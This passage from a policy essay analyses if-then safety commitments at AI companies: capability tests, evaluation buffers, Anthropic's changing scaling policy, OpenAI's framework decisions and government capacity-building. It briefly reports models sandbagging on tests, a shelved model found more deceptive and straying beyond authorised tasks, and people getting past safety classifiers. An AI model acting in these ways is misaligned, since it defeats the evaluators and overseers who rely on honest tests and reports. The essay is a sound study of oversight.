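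The results also don't give a growth rate for the buffer formula. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did, so a developer that looked only at success rates would have found no intermediate score at which to set a trigger. Now that two models beat the network every time, success rates on it can no longer distinguish stronger models. AISI had spent five months building the network, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." New tests also take time to build, and their builders can misjudge how long they will remain useful.

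METR's tasks are further from real danger. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check, while most real work is messier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own staff's tasks, none met the standard it expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with companies' data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

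On this evidence, a trigger based on time horizons might go off too early. But the gap between performance on benchmarks and in ordinary work may not apply to attacks. One success in a hundred may be enough for a hacker who can try a thousand times, even though an employer wants an assistant that almost always succeeds.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, and the true level can be far higher. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common software flaw. When another team gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Nobody had retrained the model, so a developer that ran its tests only after increasing computing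 power would have missed the change.

If a model is sandbagging, perhaps because it recognises the test, extra training can sometimes bring out the hidden ability. But Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only where people can supply examples of what to do, which they can't do for attacks that no human has discovered.

Arguing that a model lacks a capability is becoming harder. Painter describes a set of AI research tasks that METR designed to take human experts eight hours. By early 2025, models did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter suggests that companies may have to use other triggers, such as incident reports or data on how much their own researchers use AI.

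To assess automated AI research, evaluators already depend heavily on what the developer tells them. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR also concluded that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on the model's performance on a single task and what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview. METR later had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check its reasoning.

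### Whether safeguards will be ready, and whether they will work

An engineer can estimate fairly well how long it takes to build a secure server room. The time needed for other safeguards is much less certain because nobody yet knows how to build them. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that making models reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything was an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution within a given time. Anthropic conceded in its first policy that its higher safety levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs". Painter mentions a debate about whether companies can protect their models from theft by governments at all.

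If a safeguard may take either 12 or 36 months to develop, a developer that wants to be ready in both cases has to plan for 36. If it tests every three months and capability doubles every six, the buffer has to be a factor of 2^6.5, or about 90. The trigger would then be at about 1% of the dangerous level and would catch many harmless models. No buffer is large enough if the safeguard turns out to be impossible.

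Lead times also vary between companies. One person told Painter that a start-up with fewer than 30 employees might have to stop all its research and move the whole team to security to meet the stricter requirements. If a rule gave every company the same 12 months to comply, some would have no realistic chance of doing so.

Even a finished safeguard may not work. Barnett and Thiergart argue that red-team tests are reassuring only if the testers are better at finding weaknesses than real attackers. A developer can give its red team advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. But the red team loses those advantages if someone steals the weights, so the case for one safeguard can depend on another. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a government's resources and skills.

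This uncertainty changes who should support the commitment. The earlier break-even probability of 1.25%, or 1 ÷ (100 − 20), assumed that the safeguards would prevent all the expected harm. If they prevent only half, the break-even probability rises to 1 ÷ (50 − 20), or 3.3%. If they prevent a quarter, it is 1 ÷ (25 − 20), or 20%, the same as for building fully effective safeguards immediately. If they prevent a fifth or less, the commitment is not worth having at any probability, and the developer would need a different response, such as not building the model.

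### Ways to depend less on forecasts

Developers can be more cautious instead of relying on some of these forecasts, but doing so has drawbacks. The table shows how changes to the plan would affect the necessary buffer.

| Plan | Buffer if capability doubles every 6 months | Buffer if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months, 12 months to build safeguards | 5.7 | 13.5 |
| Monthly tests | 4.5 | 9.5 |
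| Half of the safeguard work done in advance | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| All safeguards ready in advance | 1.4 | 1.7 |

With a wider buffer of 13.5, the developer needs only to be confident that the doubling time won't fall below four months, and no longer needs an accurate forecast of growth. If the doubling time turns out to be six months, the alarm comes 22.5 months before the danger instead of 15, and the safeguards are finished 7.5 months before they are needed. A wider buffer also causes more of the false alarms that put sceptics off.

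**Frequent testing.** Measuring growth more often reduces the need to predict it between tests. But monthly tests reduce the buffer only from 5.7 to 4.5, because most of the 15 months is construction time. They also take a lot of work, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon. Developers can instead test after a set increase in computing power. In its first framework, OpenAI promised new tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Such tests protect against a sudden acceleration in training, but they would not catch a jump like GPT-4 Turbo's, which came from better supporting software.

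Under precautionary triggering, a developer can act as soon as it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting for proof. It then relies less on predicting the order in which capabilities emerge or on interpreting ambiguous results correctly. OpenAI gained 25 days this way with Astra, which is useful but far less than the 12 months in the example. This approach becomes more burdensome as models improve. Once models pass every practical test, developers can rule out very little, which Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", and safeguards that were meant to be conditional become permanent.

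Barnett and Thiergart would apply this kind of caution to the tests too. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and to halt development if outside experts find the justifications inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would take little effort and would open the forecasts to criticism. But Barnett and Thiergart also think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, so strictly enforcing the rule could amount to a pause now. Sceptics who accepted an if-then commitment to avoid a pause would have no reason to accept such a rule.

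Building all the safeguards in advance removes the need to forecast lead times and nearly all of the need to forecast growth. But the developer then pays for them whether or not the danger arrives, so even if they are fully effective, the break-even probability goes back up to about 20%.

Starting early on only part of the work is a reasonable compromise. Suppose the developer does half of it now, for 10 units, and the other half when the trigger is reached. It spends 11 units in advance, including the test, and the break-even probability is 11 ÷ (100 − 10), or about 12%. If it keeps the original buffer of 5.7 and capability doubles every four months instead of the forecast six, it gets 10 months' warning and needs only nine because it started early.

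Security for model weights is a good candidate for this early work because it protects against several threats and can take a long time to build. Painter says the commitments already prompt some early work, since companies hire more security and safety staff once they realise that unfinished safeguards could delay their next model. But early hiring can't guarantee a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build. If a model reaches the tripwire before anyone works out how, the developer must either stop or go ahead without the safeguard.

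## What happened when companies adopted if-then commitments

Anthropic's policy implied that it would stop if the required safeguards were not ready. By 2025, some of its staff doubted that it could build the next set in time, and in February 2026 it dropped the implied promise. OpenAI had to apply its own framework in September 2026, when one of its models reached the framework's highest threshold.

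### From the first policy to working safeguards

In September 2023, Anthropic was the first company to publish an if-then policy for catastrophic risks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy paired dangerous capabilities with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of required safeguards. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

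In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalls hoping that the policy would make its own staff hurry to finish the safeguards a launch depended on, and that other companies would copy it. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act too. It expected to need their help because a single company probably couldn't implement the highest safeguards alone.

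A year later, Anthropic found that it had not met every requirement of the policy. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged the added risk minimal. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them.

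Anthropic reached the first serious tripwire in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that its models gave novices little help with biological weapons. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which included classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. The safeguards also limited how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes model weights harder to steal.

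Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, believes Anthropic would not have built such strong classifiers without the policy. Many departments had to cooperate, including the teams that run production systems, handle customers' complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and deal with partners who sell access to the models. A published goal gave them a reason to prioritize the work. Karnofsky led the policy's rewrite, so he knows the history well but has a stake in how people judge it. He is unsure whether the classifiers were worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from duller security work.

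Anthropic also relaxed its ASL-3 security standard that month. Version 2.2 of its policy, effective on 14 May 2025, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Some employees had thought the standard required stopping even skilled colleagues with authorised access from stealing the model weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

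The classifiers are imperfect. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guessed in a comment on Karnofsky's post that anyone could get past any current model's protections in about ten hours. The demonstration he cited involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not then cover. But one of the people behind it replied that they had later got past the biological filters too, in roughly 40 hours, and had reported the flaw, which Anthropic fixed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed another gap in its classifiers, which it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report.

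Other companies followed Anthropic, as it had hoped. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have adopted one.

### The zone of ambiguity

By 2025, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. This put them in the "zone of ambiguity", where the company could not make a strong case that the risk was low or that it was high.

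To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large randomised trial in a "wet lab", where people handle real biological materials. The results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial finished. If a trial takes nine months and a new model appears every three, its results would apply to a model three generations old. Finding that the old model helped novices would still be evidence of danger, since its successors probably help them too, but finding that it did not would offer little reassurance about current models.

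The same thing happened with automated research. The policy's lower threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

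When Anthropic was unsure whether its model was dangerous, it could act as though it were, as it did in May 2025. But a company with that uncertainty has a weak case for asking rivals and governments to accept heavy burdens. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to come early enough to prevent harm but late enough for a company's warnings to persuade governments.

Anthropic wrote the first policy shortly before the first international AI safety summit, when prospects for strict regulation were near their peak. It concluded that by early 2026 policymakers had come to favour competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

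### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

Anthropic's main argument was the one behind escape clauses, that a pause would give less careful rivals the lead. It added that it would then be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause because of this forecast about its rivals. Karnofsky argues that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that raising the alarm on ambiguous evidence would make Anthropic look deluded.

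The higher safeguards also looked infeasible, because the next thresholds seemed to require protecting model weights from states. According to a RAND study that Anthropic cites, security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing such thresholds within two years. He saw no way to be ready in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have much the same effect.

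Karnofsky also describes how the threat of a pause affected Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could be "extremely damaging to the company" and that the public would probably gain little from it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

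An example with made-up figures shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed leads to a pause that costs the company 40 units. If the company stays silent and the model really has crossed, it expects to lose 50 units through lawsuits, embarrassment and its own share of the harm. A company that weighs only these costs will declare when the probability of a crossing is above 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. If declaring leads only to extra reporting that costs 5 units, the company will declare when the probability is above 10%. Replacing the pause with reporting should therefore make companies declare sooner, but a declaration would then achieve much less.

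### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

Habryka considers the change a broken promise. By Habryka's account, Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and several told critics to hold it to the thresholds. Habryka quotes Evan Hubinger, who had once told a critic that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that this accurately described the text at the time but did not guarantee that the text would stay the same. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

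Karnofsky answers that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted the policies to speed up work on safeguards, test practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He had always expected big revisions, and his earlier writing included escape clauses. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky was consistent and directs the complaint at other employees.

The policy's text partly supports both sides. Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. A footnote to the first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover cases where any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The promise was always conditional,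 but a reader could easily miss the condition, and Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave.

Anthropic also changed the policy without invoking the escape clause. Invoking it would have required Anthropic to press the US government to act. Karnofsky feared that this would alarm nobody and would teach other companies to scrap their commitments once those commitments became inconvenient. He preferred to make the change openly and early. This is a reasonable defence of the timing, but the clause, which was Anthropic's safeguard against unfair competition, played no formal part in the decision.

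Habryka concludes that if-then commitments were a waste of resources and that people worried about AI should have pushed for immediate limits. The classifiers are evidence that the effort was not a complete waste. It is also unclear whether governments that were unwilling to act as thresholds approached would have agreed to slow AI down before any thresholds existed.

### What replaced the pause

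Alongside its risk reports, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls "ambitious, yet achievable". The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its progress toward them. Karnofsky compares setting such goals to a runner trying for a personal best, who runs faster than if they were trying for a world record.

Anthropic has met some of these goals early. It planned to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at getting past its weapons classifiers as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October 2026. The result is useful, but a company that chooses goals it can reach and assesses its own work will meet many of them.

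Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were at first rather negative about version 3.0, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic likelier to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on reflection, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also welcome reports that cover models used only inside the company. But they worry that competitors will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". They would have liked it to promise minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval for releasing very capable models. They also thought that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals for legislation have since partly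 addressed this criticism.

The new policy's first big test was the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic meets if it sees AI help double its rate of progress, or expects it to. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

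According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend.

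Under the old policy, according to Karnofsky, a similar threshold would have required a pause or slowdown. The new policy calls for security research, closer monitoring of AI development, and reports that outsiders review. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic declared the new threshold met nine days before a stock market flotation that raised more than $81 billion. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that companies will be more candid when they have less to lose by it. But Anthropic made the announcement in a filing for investors, and Zinner found no separate notice in its newsroom, so laws against misleading investors may partly explain the disclosure.

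Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei wrote in an essay that the pause was meant to let safety and security keep up. The pause covers release, while the old policy also covered development. In the same essay, Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary.

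### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

Once OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking on 1 September, OpenAI's framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards. But the framework let OpenAI decide what those safeguards should be, so the halt could last a week or a year depending on how demanding OpenAI made them.

In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates Critical for hacking. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off, so the results support that rating but could not show whether the safeguards were good enough for release.

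Between those two models, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

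None of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework concerns deception or exceeding instructions, so no published tripwire forced this decision. OpenAI gave up a planned launch anyway, which shows that a company can act on worrying results without a tripwire. But outsiders cannot tell in advance how bad a result would have to be for OpenAI to give up another launch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model it did release scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. If OpenAI compares each model with the last one, it will catch a decline but may never check whether the earlier model was safe enough.

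### Outside assessors inside the companies

Both companies have since let outsiders examine their work more closely. The change is clearest in METR's reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not. That month, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Under the new terms, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports.

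OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Such assessors can disagree with a company in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. But assessors cannot order a delay, and redactions can hide their reasons.

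Suitable reviewers are also hard to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and to request reviews itself.

### Rules and judgements

The companies had written rules before all of these decisions, but the rules settled less than one might expect.

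| Decision | What the company had fixed beforehand | What it judged at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025 | The capability and most of the safeguards | Whether it could still rule the capability out, and which insiders to defend against |
| Anthropic drops the implied pause, February 2026 | Its right to revise the policy | Rivals' likely behaviour and what safeguards were feasible |
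| OpenAI rates Astra Critical, September 2026 | The threshold, and a halt until it specified safeguards | The evidence and the content of the safeguards |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Company standards, but no published tripwire for deception | Whether the shortfall justified giving up the launch |
| Anthropic declares the research threshold met, November 2026 | A doubling of the rate of progress | What future models would do |
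| Anthropic pauses general release, November 2026 | Its freedom to pause at any time | Whether safety work was keeping up |

The activation of ASL-3 comes closest to the original idea, while the two decisions to hold models back relied much more on judgement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects this pattern to continue. He thinks the company will change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and will act on an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't crossed one. He would still like companies to honour thresholds that seem not to matter, since a commitment is worth little if it applies only when the company already agrees with it.

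Anthropic has kept changing its thresholds. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new definitions for automated research and novel weapons introduced since the previous report in February. Some of the changes made the definitions clearer. In April, for example, Anthropic specified that "doubling" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity, which is easier to double.

### Failures of forecasting, measurement and incentives

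People often say that if-then commitments failed because companies cannot be trusted or the tests are poor. Anthropic's record shows both problems and a third, separate one.

Anthropic wrongly expected governments to become more willing to act as models grew more dangerous. It hoped to find a way to meet the higher security standards, though Habryka had told employees for years that security against states was unachievable without drastic measures. Forecasts of AI progress were also wrong. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

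Measurement fails when nobody can tell whether a model has already crossed the threshold, even with good access and no reason to bias the answer. Examples include the wet-lab trial and the question of whether Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled by July. METR saw the private data and had no models to sell, but most of the relevant researchers there still considered a crossing plausible, though they leaned towards "not yet".

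Incentives fail when the evidence supports a conclusion that the company has a reason to avoid. One check is to show the same evidence to someone without that reason. METR's criticism of the February report and the difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of its acceleration in August both suggest that incentives may have failed, but neither proves it. Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below 2, so the public statement was accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

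The two problems need different remedies. Better biology tests would not have stopped Anthropic from fearing its rivals, and even a perfectly honest company would not have known whether its models could help a novice make a weapon.

### What binding law could change

Law could help most by changing incentives. In the earlier example, suppose that 30 of the 40 units a company loses from a delay come from rivals gaining ground. If a law made every rival stop at the same threshold, the company would lose only 10 units by declaring it crossed, and would do so when the probability was above 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, instead of 80%. If the law also imposed a 50-unit fine for concealment, the figure would fall to 10%, the same as if no pause were required, but the pause would still happen.

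The effect is weaker if the law doesn't cover some rivals. If foreign companies account for half of the competitive loss, a delay still loses the company 25 units, and without the fine it would wait until a crossing was 50% likely. Present laws do less than this because each company sets its own thresholds. To remove the conflict of interest, someone other than the company would have to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should probably judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

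Measurement problems are harder to fix by law. A government can pay for trials, give assessors access and limit redactions, but it cannot make an ambiguous result clear. It can decide whether, in the meantime, the developer must show that a model is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous. It can also give researchers more time. If new models came every nine months instead of every three, the model tested in a nine-month trial would still be the latest one until about the time the trial ended. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing proposals on the speed of AI research as well as on the release of dangerous models.

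Writing thresholds into law does not make the forecasts behind them more accurate, and it can lock in bad forecasts. Anthropic's lower threshold for automated research lasted eleven months, from March 2025 to February 2026, and a legislature might have needed longer to replace it. But Anthropic's original plan relied on governments to act once models came near the thresholds. If a law already set enforceable thresholds, companies would no longer have to predict whether governments would pass one in time.

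## Building government capacity to act later

A government that distrusts today's thresholds can delay writing them into law and use the time to prepare better ones. It can hire experts, learn to test AI models and collect information from the companies that build them. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, which has long studied irreversible decisions.

### What an open choice is worth

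Economists worked out the main idea in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will approve too many irreversible projects, even if they are indifferent to risk.

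Suppose that clearing a forest for farmland earns 100 units. In ten years, biologists will know whether the forest's species are worth 200 units (a 40% chance) or only 20. Keeping the forest for good is worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = 92 on average, so a planner who had to decide today would clear it. But the planner can also wait ten years and clear the forest only if the species turn out to be worth little. Clearing it then earns 90, because ten years of harvests are gone. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 90 = 134, which is 34 more than clearing the forest now. (The figures are illustrative.)

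This gain of 34 is the option value, the worth of being able to decide later, when more is known. OECD's *Quasi-option value* measures it in this way, against the better of the two commitments available today. The older measure, which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, interprets as a value of information, assumes that the forest is still standing after ten years. If K is the value of keeping the forest from then on and C the value of clearing it then, the older measure is

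E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C]),

where E means the average. Here it is 134 − 92 = 42. It can never be negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author", used the averages anyway.

Waiting is worthwhile only if someone learns something in the meantime. If the biologists still knew nothing after ten years, waiting would be worth 92 at most, and the planner should clear the forest now. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the planner decided. This is only partly true of AI. People learn a lot about advanced models by building them, so a government that stopped development would also stop some of the learning. A government may also never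 find out how well a company protects its models unless it asks.

### Bad laws and catastrophes are both hard to undo

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". A power company that has to install pollution filters cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But the pollution may do permanent damage in the meantime, which is a reason to act early.

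In Pindyck's simplest model, the harm from pollution fluctuates randomly and the cost of adopting a policy is unrecoverable. The government should act only when the harm reaches γ ÷ (γ − 1) times the ordinary break-even level, where γ depends on the discount rate and how much the harm fluctuates. With a discount rate of 4%, fluctuations of 20% a year and no upward trend, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the break-even level. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, adds political inflexibility to the reasons policies are hard to reverse, and notes that this effect is often larger than that of irreversible environmental damage.

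AI laws can outlive their usefulness. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so correcting a mistaken AI law could take years. Laws against regulation can also close off choices. In 2025, Congress considered banning states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

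But nobody can repeal a catastrophe. Pindyck's pollution does a little more harm each year, whereas an AI catastrophe might happen before the government has learned whether to expect one. Suppose that a strict law costs 30 units, cannot be repealed, and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 100 and has a 40% chance of happening. Passing the law now costs 30, and never passing it has an expected cost of 40. If the government waits until it knows whether the danger is real, and always finds out in time, the expected cost is only 0.4 × 30 = 12. If *q* is the chance that a real catastrophe arrives before the answer does, the expected cost of waiting is

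0.4 × (100*q* + 30(1 − *q*)) = 12 + 28*q*.

Waiting is better than passing the law now as long as *q* is below about 64%. Waiting costs 26 if *q* is 50% and 34.4 if it is 80%, so the government should wait in the first case and pass the law in the second. Option value can therefore support either side of the argument over AI regulation, depending on a forecast of timing.

### "Radical optionality"

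Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, want governments to avoid overregulation for now while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They base their case on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that "transformative AI" will arrive within ten years, bringing a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
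- People are profoundly uncertain about what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, and how best to manage them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- The necessary institutions take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

They do not try to prove the first assumption. In a shorter July version of the argument, Bullock (2026) allows 15 years instead of ten. For the third assumption, they compare AI to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy.

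None of the four assumptions is about whether AI will do more good than harm, so optimists and pessimists could accept them all. But Winter and Bullock's advice to hold off on strict rules also relies on a "rough" rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long term. Someone who thinks AI is an exception could accept all four assumptions and still want strict rules now.

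Their main measures overlap with Clark's "no regret" list, and the state and EU laws already contain versions of some of them.

| Measure | What a government could do with it later | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to government and publishing safety information | Notice a danger early and write rules that fit it | Leaked trade secrets, or too much paperwork |
| Whistleblower protection | Hear about dangers that a company conceals | Frivolous lawsuits, or staff leaving with secrets |
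| Testing capacity and expert staff | Check companies' claims for itself | Mostly taxpayers' money |
| Definitions that an agency can update | Keep covering the most capable models | Less democratic control, and less certainty for start-ups |
| Security standards for AI companies | Control a model that nobody has stolen | Little while voluntary, more as a condition of contracts |

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, illustrates the case for updatable definitions. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, while an agency authorized to change it could have done so much faster. But legislators had probably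 added the threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them, and letting an agency change it would have removed that reassurance.

Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that a company has broken the law, but a company could endanger the public without doing so. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown flaws in software. Anthropic warned people about it, but releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal. SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if handling such risks is part of their job. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who tells the government about a "substantial and specific" danger.

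### Whether the burden is really negligible

Winter and Bullock say their measures would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies. This claim is most convincing for reporting requirements. By their account, a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details but did not object to the principle. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

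The burden grows with each step. Once reporting works, Winter and Bullock want independent auditors to check whether companies' safety plans are adequate and whether the companies follow them, which they concede is "not quite as light-touch". Very strict security would also slow research, as Clark warned. The claim is therefore fair for the first version of each measure but weaker for the versions that would give a government the most control.

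The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on keeping their options open. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify its cost "a thousand times over in expectation". But this depends on the size of the benefit. If $100 trillion is at stake, a 5% chance of saving a hundredth of it is worth $50 billion, while a 5% chance of saving a millionth is worth $5 million. A government could easily spend more than $5 million on a programme that does very little.

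Stakes this high might also justify some loss of innovation, yet Winter and Bullock treat lost innovation as the only loss that really matters. They reply that AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that restrictions in democracies might achieve little while authoritarian states continued their research. Both replies may be right, but they are less certain forecasts than the prediction that a trained inspector will be useful.

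### When the capacity pays for itself

Suppose that capacity costs 1 unit now and cuts the loss from a dangerous transition to powerful AI from 100 to 20. It saves 80 if the transition happens, so the break-even probability is 1 ÷ 80, or 1.25%. If there is an even chance that the transition comes before the capacity is ready, the expected saving falls to 40 and the break-even probability doubles to 2.5%. In general,

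break-even probability = cost ÷ (chance of being ready in time × loss avoided).

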